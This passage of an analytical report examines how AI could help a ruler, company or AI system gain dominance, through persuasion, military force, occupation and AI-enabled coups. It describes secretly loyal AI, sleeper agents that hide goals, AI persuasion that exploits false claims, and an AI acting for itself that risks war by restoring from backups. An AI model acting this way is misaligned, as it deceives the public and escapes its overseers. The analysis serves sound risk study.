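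The methods also affect each other. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A dictator's toolkit*, found that dictators who co-opt people through political parties and a legislature use less censorship but more torture and political imprisonment. They argue that a parliament brings likely opponents to where the ruler can watch them, so he has less need to annoy everybody with censorship. But a rival can use a seat in parliament to build a following, which gives the ruler more reason to jail particular people. Accepting a ministry may therefore put someone in more danger than staying out of politics.

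It is harder to establish whether these methods work, because rulers repress most when they are already in trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make repression look useless or harmful even if it helped. *Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy* accounts for this two-way relationship and finds that repression makes dictators more likely to survive. An earlier conference abstract by the same author, Escriba-Folch, says there is broad evidence that loyalty and co-optation help. Neither source shows which method helps more, or whether a ruler could drop one of them. Other studies of repression have reached conflicting conclusions. *Tenure through Tyranny?* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2022) also notes that research on how long leaders last has focused mostly on institutions and the economy, and less on what governments and their opponents do to each other.

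The evidence about who removes dictators is clearer. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke the official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. This supports the theory's focus on a small group of insiders. But the public still matters, since Tunisia's army abandoned Ben Ali only after a mass uprising.

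AI already makes it cheaper to watch people and needs fewer staff to do it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that authorities have used to monitor or classify people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that can support authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. One was that rules requiring human oversight achieved little when the people using the system didn't follow them. Keeping an official in the process therefore limits a ruler only if the official actually examines cases and is willing to refuse. (Six hand-picked systems can't show how common the problem is.)

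### When states no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their influence without anyone planning to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most people to obey the law without being forced. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give its soldiers' families political rights.

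AI could remove a government's dependence on people's cooperation one piece at a time. If AI systems produced most of the country's output, the government could live on taxes from their profits. If they did most of the policing and fighting, it would have less to fear from mass protests or soldiers refusing orders. If they drafted and interpreted the law, people might struggle to understand the rules they lived under. Competition would push governments in this direction, because a state that kept people in these jobs could fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

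Kulveit and colleagues compare states that no longer need their taxpayers to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. These governments tax their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and their citizens are less involved in politics. But losing the need for taxpayers doesn't automatically make a state stop serving them if strong institutions are already in place. Norway has a great deal of oil money, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one.

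Another reason for doubt is that democracies spend enormous sums on pensions and healthcare for retired people, who do little paid work and rarely serve in armies. They do so partly because retired people vote. In selectorate theory, automating a job in a democracy doesn't remove anyone from the winning coalition, because a politician needs votes to win office no matter who does the work.

However, votes count only if someone makes the loser leave office. A president who cancelled an election today would need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse. Pensioners benefit from this possible refusal even though they aren't soldiers. A government whose machines would enforce any order could ignore an election more easily. Voting rights might therefore survive the automation of factories but not of the army, unless someone other than the ruler could stop the machines from obeying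 an unlawful order.

A more general objection is that people would see this coming and use their votes, laws and money to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken those tools. But the companies wouldn't necessarily succeed. Governments already tax and regulate powerful industries despite heavy lobbying.

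AI systems might also help their users to resist. If everyone had an assistant that reliably served their interests, it could warn them about a harmful law and help them to organise against it. But Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not be enough. An assistant could help a citizen to act while the government still needs her, but it can't make the government go on needing her.

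This process would make co-optation much easier for a controller who does want power. In the example, the ruler shut off the water once he depended on only 100 people. A country could come to depend on as few people through thousands of separate decisions to save money, and its next ruler would then have only a very small group to win over.

### Persuasion as a cheaper way to get consent

A controller might not need to pay people if its AI could persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

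In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

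Some of the human persuaders were the best of 1,154 members of the public who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
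|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. This matters for whether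 their agreement counts as consent, because if a ruler wins a referendum with false claims, the voters have agreed to something other than what they will get.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity on the streets for years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. But the canvassers had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the experiment didn't test them in the setting where they had learned to fundraise.

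These experiments did not measure political loyalty. People risk nothing by changing their answer to a survey question about policy, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received, to a charity that few people oppose. A colonel deciding whether to obey an unlawful order risks prison or death. He also hears from his family and fellow officers, and perhaps from an AI system on the other side, whereas each conversation in the experiments had only one persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuaders people already know and trust might do better than the strangers in their experiments.

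The effects also faded, so a ruler who needed someone's loyalty for years couldn't rely on one conversation. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

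His AI could talk to the same person many times, though, especially if it was also the assistant that person used every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. They also point out that companies that build persuasive AI can choose which positions it argues for. If every party in an election used the same company's model, the company could help one of them by making the model argue less well for the others.

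## Gaining dominance by force and what limits it

A controller that couldn't attract or buy enough support might try force. It would then have to defeat whoever fought back, prevent retaliation severe enough to make victory worthless, and govern the survivors. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. The United States quickly toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, then struggled for years to govern either country.

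The controller in this section is usually a state, because states own most of the world's weapons.

| Task | Scarce input | What more AI labour speeds up | What still takes time or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating armed opposition | Large numbers of good weapons | Design, planning, operating the weapons | Factories, energy and tests |
| Preventing retaliation | Confidence that almost nothing will survive | Analysing intelligence | Building defences, and a full test that nobody can run |
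| Governing afterwards | Reliable people on the spot | Patrols, surveillance, paperwork | Information and obedience from the inhabitants |

### Defeating armed opposition

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that AI might produce brilliant ideas for a new weapon, but argues that somebody would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions, and teach an army to use it.

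Suppose a weapon normally takes three years to design, one year to test and four years to produce in useful numbers. AI that designed it a hundred times as fast would cut the total from eight years to just over five. If robots also doubled the speed of production, the total would fall to just over three years. Testing would then take a third of the time, and it is hard to speed up because engineers have to find out how the weapon behaves in bad weather and against an enemy trying to defeat it.

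Manufacturing capacity might not limit a leader for long. If robot factories could double their output every year, as some estimates of an industrial explosion suggest, a state could make 32 times as many weapons after five years. Fearon himself thinks the most important military effect of AI may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than any other's.

Cleverness and speed may also matter less in battle than in chess. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that there are fewer chances to win decisive victories through genius than people might naively expect, and considers whether speed could be decisive instead. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they would be exposed to better targeting. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer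 Nagorno-Karabakh, but drones also helped Ukraine stop Russian advances.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A cyberweapon that could destroy another country's infrastructure might give a state such a lead. The state could then coerce most of the world, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But it would not be dominant in this report's sense, since the other nuclear powers could still refuse its demands on anything they cared about enough.

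### When the army has to choose a side

A faction that seizes power inside a state faces a different kind of armed opposition, because the soldiers who could stop it and those who might help it belong to the same army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana. He concluded that coups are mostly coordination problems. Soldiers don't want to fight their comrades or be on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The side that everyone expects to win usually wins, even if it is smaller or less popular.

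Suppose an army has ten brigades, and each commander will join a coup if he expects at least five others to join. All ten might join even if they dislike the plotters, but none will if they all expect each other to stay loyal. When armed officers seized Spain's parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos condemned them on television, most commanders stayed loyal, and the coup collapsed within a day.

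A faction in this position lacks a shared belief among soldiers that it will win, and more AI planners wouldn't create one. Machines that obeyed only the faction would help it much more, because they wouldn't wait to see what soldiers did.

### Why nuclear weapons change the contest

North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. North Korea is now quite safe from invasion because it could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

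He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. To avoid this contest, the stronger side would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate (its "second-strike capability").

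Several writers think AI could do that. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, says the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result a "strategic monopoly" and say its owner might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the conquistadors needed tens of thousands of local allies, so the comparison is less favourable to a superpower acting alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a slower route, in which the leader hampers its rivals' AI projects while building an economic, then industrial and finally military advantage.

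In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove a rival's second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or intercept whatever the rival launched. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable against a major nuclear power.

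### How certain the attacker must be

Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear weapons, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each of them, independently of the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an equation for how much victory must be worth before a first strike pays:

smallest prize worth attacking for = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π,

where π is the chance of complete success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. The table sets *I* at zero.

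| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors | Smallest prize, as a share of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 3 | 1,940% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 | 35% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 0.03 | 3% |

An attacker that was 99% reliable would almost certainly suffer retaliation, but one that knew it was 99.99% reliable could justify attacking for a fairly modest gain.

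The assumption of independence matters because, in reality, one mistake could let many of the rival's weapons survive. If there were a 10% chance that the rival had a hiding place the attacker had never suspected, π could not exceed 90%, however well everything else worked.

The same paper argues that this kind of deterrence fails in a race to AGI because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser couldn't strike back. But whether the winner could achieve such dominance is disputed. If the loser's submarines were still at sea when the winner finished its AI, *D* would be as large as before.

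The equation also treats retaliation as all or nothing. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this. Many academics think even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the rest would be pointless. Under the "damage limitation" approach, long US government policy, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the first row of the table looks less absurd, because the attack would cut the number of weapons facing the attacker from 300 to about three. How much damage is acceptable is a political question that better AI doesn't resolve.

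### What AI labour could and couldn't provide

AI could help most with analysing information. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more intelligence on mobile missile launchers than its analysts can process. AI systems could work through it and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search.

Submarines would be harder to find, because the oceans are vast and water blocks most signals. An attacker would also have to find all of them, since one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

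The defender would react too, often more cheaply than the attacker. It could add decoys, move its launchers more often or hide them better, and much of this requires no advanced AI. The political scientist Edward Geist argues that some of the attacker's problems may be beyond any computer because information is missing and there are too many possible combinations, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

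Missile defence depends more heavily on factories, and adding decoys costs an attacker less than adding interceptors costs the defender. Winter-Levy mentions US plans that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Robot factories could make interceptors much cheaper, but rivals would see the system being built and could respond before it was ready, if necessary with weapons that aren't delivered by missile.

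Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent nuclear retaliation either. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

All of this would have to work on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real nuclear power, because the rehearsal would look like an attack, and simulations are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of its target. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a claim that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon. Even if the system were right 99.99% of the time, there might be no way to prove that to the president.

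### Which side adapts faster

Most of these doubts assume that the defender has time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, points out that nuclear weapons and missiles improved slowly enough during the Cold War for each side to protect its forces as the other advanced. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike.

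Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether the leader gains advantages faster than its rivals adapt. He cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. OpenAI, in a paper on AI and international security, imagines AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. Twenty years of ordinary progress would take two, but a navy would still need many years to replace a submarine. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by the time that submarine retired.

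In that example, the science speeds up, but the building of sensors and the discovery of ways to avoid them might not. If all three sped up equally, the balance might hardly change. The more dangerous case is a breakthrough that needs no new hardware, such as software that can suddenly interpret intelligence the leader already has. Rivals might not notice, so they wouldn't respond. Even then, Winter-Levy expects governments to need time to test the capability, change their plans and decide whether to risk using it.

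The forum essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that how well the country can use it depends on its own AI. China would probably remain safe because it could use AI to improve its deterrent faster than the United States could undermine it. Russia has many more weapons than China but little ability to compete in AI, so its economy and forces could become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. These are one writer's quick judgments, but they explain why the same AI lead could be decisive against one nuclear state and not another.

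They also suggest that Fearon's argument is strongest when a defender has time and knows what is coming. He shows convincingly that such a defender has many good options. He says much less about a defender who falls decades behind within a few years, though he acknowledges that such delays could matter. He is right that if we let a hypothetical AI do anything physically possible, including controlling people's minds, there is little left to discuss.

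A disarming advantage over China or Russia therefore seems unlikely unless progress is very fast, rivals can't copy the lead, and the attacker is willing to trust an untested system. Barnett and Scher, who expect superintelligence soon, also list converting an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges for an American national project.

An AI system acting for itself might accept worse odds. A commenter on the forum essay suggests that such a system could lose 99% of its own side, restore itself from backups and still consider the war a success. The essay's author replies that a controller who cares about the distant future and has little to lose now needs a much smaller lead before attacking. The same could become true of a government whose economy no longer needed its citizens. But an AI system would have to be sure that its backups would survive, along with the power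 stations and factories that kept them running.

Seeking a disarming advantage can be dangerous even if the search fails. States that fear for their deterrent may disperse their weapons or let lower-ranking officers launch them, and both make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

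### Governing afterwards

Suppose the controller has won and must govern 30 million people who don't want it there. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, observed that the British used about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, the controller would need 600,000 soldiers and police. Even if AI systems and robots filled 90% of those posts, it would need 60,000 people.

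A state could find 60,000 people, but a faction of twelve could not, and any of the 60,000 might refuse an order. Governing all 8 billion people at the same ratio would take 160 million personnel, or 16 million if 90% of the posts were automated. The number falls to 160,000 only if machines fill 99.9% of them. The last few per cent of posts therefore matter most, and they probably involve the work that is hardest to automate, such as negotiating with local leaders or deciding which informers to trust.

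The ratio is not very reliable. The US Army's 2006 manual on counterinsurgency treated 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum, but Quinlivan had based it on a few cases. Jeffrey Friedman tested it on 171 campaigns in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). He found that governments with more troops per inhabitant did better on average, but he found no jump in success at 20 per 1,000. Governments send more troops to harder wars, so a simple comparison may underestimate how much the troops help.

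Individual cases vary widely. By Quinlivan's ratio, the Allies would have needed about 1.4 million personnel in Japan after 1945. They had fewer than half a million troops and faced no insurgency, because the emperor had told his people to surrender and the Japanese police and civil service kept working. The occupation of Iraq in 2003 would have needed about 500,000 troops. The US-led coalition had fewer than 200,000, dissolved the Iraqi army, and soon faced a serious insurgency. The cooperation of local institutions seems to have mattered at least as much as troop numbers, so an occupier still has reason to co-opt officials after winning a war.

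More guards may not help much if they don't know whom to guard against. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas argues that armed groups depend on civilians to tell them who is helping the enemy, and that civilians usually inform for whichever side controls the area. AI surveillance could reduce this dependence, but the inhabitants might also use AI to hide, organise or feed the occupier false information. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite its unquestionable technological superiority.

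A controller doesn't always have to govern the people it defeats. If it wanted only to stop others from building advanced AI, it would need inspectors at data centres and a credible threat, but it wouldn't need to police the whole population. A controller that wanted only minerals or land, and didn't care what happened to the inhabitants, might need even fewer people. Quinlivan's ratio describes the force needed to keep order, so it doesn't limit a controller that has no need to keep order.

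### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argues that conquering an industrial society can be profitable if the occupier is ruthless enough. Nazi Germany extracted a large share of the income of occupied Western Europe with a fairly small occupying force, relying heavily on local officials and businesses. Modern economies made this easier because people depended on wages, rations and transport that the occupier could control. The Soviet Union also gained at first from its empire in Eastern Europe, which later became a burden.

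Stephen Brooks replies in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that the most advanced economies have become harder to exploit. Their wealth depends on skilled people who can leave or stop innovating, and on supply chains that cross many borders, so an invader captures only part of what it needs. A conqueror that took Taiwan's chip factories undamaged would still need Dutch machines, spare parts and willing engineers.

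Liberman and Brooks are partly describing different economies. A car factory in 1941 could keep working under guard much better than a software company can today.

AI labour could make Liberman's argument more plausible again by making occupation cheaper. Suppose the 30 million people in the example would produce $300 billion a year if they kept everything, and that their output falls as the occupier takes more, as in the earlier example of a ruler with a monopoly. The occupier could then collect at most $75 billion a year.

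| | 600,000 human personnel | 60,000 people and machines in the other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Human personnel, at $100,000 each | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Machines, at $20,000 per post | $0 | $10.8 billion |
| Left for the occupier | $15 billion | $58.2 billion |

With these invented figures, automation nearly quadruples the profit without raising output. The figures leave out the cost of the war, which could easily outweigh years of profit.

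AI could also replace the engineers who fled, which would weaken Brooks's argument. But a controller whose AI could run a captured factory could probably build one at home, so it would have less reason to capture anything except land, energy and raw materials. The inhabitants also have the least to bargain with when those are the target.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The usual example of a lead that its holder did not use to dominate is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The advantage was smaller than it looked, judging by the year-end weapon counts that the US government has since declassified.

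| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

For much of this time the United States kept the bombs in pieces, and a trained team took about two days to assemble one. In 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. If the United States had won anyway, it would have needed about 3.5 million people to govern the Soviet Union by Quinlivan's ratio, more than twice the number then serving in the American armed forces.

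So the United States could inflict terrible damage, but it could not reliably defeat the Soviet army, protect its allies from retaliation, or govern the Soviet Union afterwards. Its nuclear monopoly didn't give it much power to coerce either. While only the Americans had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

The United States also made an offer, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, the United States would give up its weapons once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking for trust during the period when the other would be most exposed, and agreements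 about AI face the same commitment problem. Historians still debate how sincere the American offer was.

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any other country's capacity to make nuclear weapons unless that country was a firm ally. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war a few days later.

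Historians and political scientists have several explanations for this restraint, and they have different implications for AI.

If the United States held back because it was too weak, a stronger leader might not hold back. The stockpile and the Harmon report support this explanation for the 1940s. But the United States still didn't attack in 1953, when it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few bombers that could reach American cities. So weakness can't be the whole explanation, although an attack would still have left Western Europe exposed to the Soviet army.

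Winter-Levy emphasises political and moral restraints. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to be the aggressor in a new war. Truman had been willing to use the bomb against Japan, so he objected less to the weapon than to starting a war with it. This kind of restraint depends on who is in charge, because neither an AI system acting for itself nor a faction that had already escaped democratic control would answer to voters.

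American officials also overestimated how long their lead would last. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. A government that thinks it has four more years feels less pressure to act than one that expects to lose its lead next month. If AI made leads larger and shorter, and the leader knew it, this source of restraint would disappear.

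Finally, the United States was already doing very well. It produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, and most of the richest countries wanted to be its allies. In terms of the break-even rule, its best lawful alternative was excellent, while even a successful war would have left it with a ruined continent to occupy. An AI leader whose companies sold to the whole world could be in a similar position, but only while it expected those sales to continue.

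## How AI workers change loyalty, capacity and control

An American president who wanted a preventive war in 1949 would have needed thousands of people to plan it, fly the bombers and keep it secret, any of whom might have refused or talked. AI systems could eventually do most of that work. Whether this helps a controller depends on how AI workers differ from people and whether the controller can rely on them. In this section, the controller is at first a head of government, an official or a company executive, and later an AI system acting for itself.

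### How AI workers differ from people

| | People | AI workers | Route this favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Take about 20 years to raise and train | Take minutes to copy, if there are enough chips | Coercion |
| Cost | Wages, plus rewards for loyalty | Chips, electricity and robots | Coercion, though it helps all three |
| Speed | Human pace | Perhaps a month's thinking in a day | Coercion |
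| Coordination | Each must guess what the others will do | Copies can share one goal and one plan | Coercion |
| Refusal | Varies from person to person | Depends on training, and is similar in every copy | Coercion if they obey one leader, alliance if they reliably refuse unlawful orders |
| Exposing wrongdoing | Anyone may talk | Depends on training and on who can read the records | Co-optation if they keep quiet |

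Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known analysis of these differences. They calculate that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Since the copies wouldn't sleep or take holidays, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption is very uncertain, but even a thousandth of that workforce would make the labour of human planners and analysts worth little. A controller could also attract allies by lending them copies, perhaps a million to a single partner. While chips are scarce, though, lending copies would leave the controller with fewer for its own use.

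Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. In the earlier occupation example, a soldier cost $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. At $18 an hour, a robot that could do a soldier's job would already be cheaper, but no such robot exists. Cheap labour matters most for coercion, where guards and police are the main cost, but it also leaves a controller more money for bribes and better terms for allies.

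The speed of AI workers helps a controller act before a parliament can meet. It helps less in forming a voluntary alliance, since the other party still decides at its own pace. Coordination matters most in a coup, because AI copies with the same instructions wouldn't have to guess which side the others would take. But they could coordinate just as easily against the controller.

The last two rows of the table depend on the fact that copies behave alike. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is only 13%, and with 1,000 people it is practically zero. Now suppose that copies of a single AI model do the work, and there is a 2% chance that this model reports plots. The plot has a 98% chance of staying secret however many copies it uses, because either all of them report it or none do. (Real people aren't fully independent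 either, since frightened colleagues often keep quiet together.)

The similarity between copies of a model could also protect the public. If developers could train a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, every copy would refuse them, whereas no one can be sure that every soldier would. A government with such a workforce would find it harder to use force and easier to prove that it would keep its promises of restraint, so it would have more reason to seek willing partners. Co-optation benefits most from workers who keep quiet, because whoever handles the accounts could usually expose a secret payment to a minister. AI systems can keep fuller records than any human witness, but those records won't expose wrongdoing if only the controller can read them.

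### Three ways to do without supporters

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Venezuela is his main example. He thinks established democracies resist military coups well but executive coups less well. A leader who attempts an executive coup has to give officials, judges and eventually soldiers a justification they can accept. American soldiers would be especially hard to recruit, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

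Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this need for supporters.

An AI workforce could have singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one leader rather than the law or an institution. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey only the commander-in-chief.

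Secret loyalty is more likely to start inside a company. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users or the public while serving somebody else. If AI systems had already replaced a company's engineers, its chief executive could have them build the same loyalty into their successors without any employee knowing. If an army later bought those successors to use as soldiers, they would secretly serve the plotters. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

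Exclusive access to the best AI is a route to dominance even if no government has given AI systems any authority. A few executives or officials with such access could use the AI for strategy, weapons design and hacking that would otherwise require a large human staff. A president could use it to outmanoeuvre the courts and the legislature if they had nothing comparable. Exclusive access would also make both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange and harder for others to detect.

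A successful plotter could use AI to replace the people who helped them, so the winning coalition might shrink to almost nobody. Ordinary citizens would lose influence too. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who took power but handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied and they needed its cooperation. Rulers who could replace striking workers with machines might not have to give up power.

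A coup by itself gives its leaders control of one state. They would gain dominance only if that state could outgrow, win over or defeat other states. Forethought therefore worries most about a coup in the country that leads in AI.

### Objections to the coup argument

Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that all three risks require AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They don't expect AI systems to be loyal to a leader by default, since legislators, journalists and military lawyers would examine a robot army closely. But they argue that leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and that competition could rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, a popular president insists on loyal AI throughout the government, and some officials resign in protest, leaving fewer people around him who object.

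Daniel Filan, interviewing Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a coup would be difficult if AI systems had loyalties as varied as people's. Davidson answered that 10% of military systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

This reply is convincing if the other systems do nothing. Inaction favours whoever moves first, even if it seems the cautious choice for a machine that can't tell who the lawful authority is. Designers could instead have the other 90% defend the existing government, and a plotter with 10% would then probably lose. But those systems would sometimes have to decide for themselves which side was lawful, and a mistake could start the fighting they were supposed to prevent. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, though they can at least talk it over with people they trust.

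### Safeguards and how they could fail

Forethought recommends many safeguards, most of which belong to four groups.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | Singular loyalty | Someone independent has to enforce them |
| Audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalty | The auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit |
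| Shared access to the best AI | Exclusive access | More people could misuse or copy it |
| Several suppliers of military AI | One loyalty spreading through a whole army | It helps only if the other systems resist |

The rules would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties into other systems. Governments would promise not to use AI for partisan purposes, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Companies would also need computer security that could stop even their own senior executives, which is unusual because security teams normally report to those executives.

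Sharing access to the best models doesn't require publishing them. A legislature, a court and an independent auditor could each use the same systems as the president without receiving the weights. That would keep the political contest more even while adding relatively few opportunities to steal the weights.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers can make a coup more likely if the uncompromised systems do nothing to stop it. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. An army that buys everything from one supplier runs a 2% risk. If it buys equally from five, and the suppliers are compromised independently, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 9.6%. By Davidson's own reasoning, a fifth of the army could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. If a coup instead needed the systems from three of the five suppliers, the risk would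 fall to about one in 13,000. An army that uses several suppliers therefore also needs a plan for what the uncompromised systems should do.

One objection to these safeguards is that a powerful leader could remove them. Forethought accepts this but gives three replies. A leader can't remove some safeguards alone, such as limits on use that a supplier enforces technically. Others would be harder to remove if they worked well and people understood why they existed. And some leaders might think of seizing power only once they had a clear opportunity, and the safeguards could prevent that opportunity from arising.

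Davidson and his co-authors also think that powerful people have reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win. This argument gets weaker as the race goes on, because once one company is clearly ahead, it and its rivals can guess who would benefit from having no rules.

### When the controller can't trust its own AI

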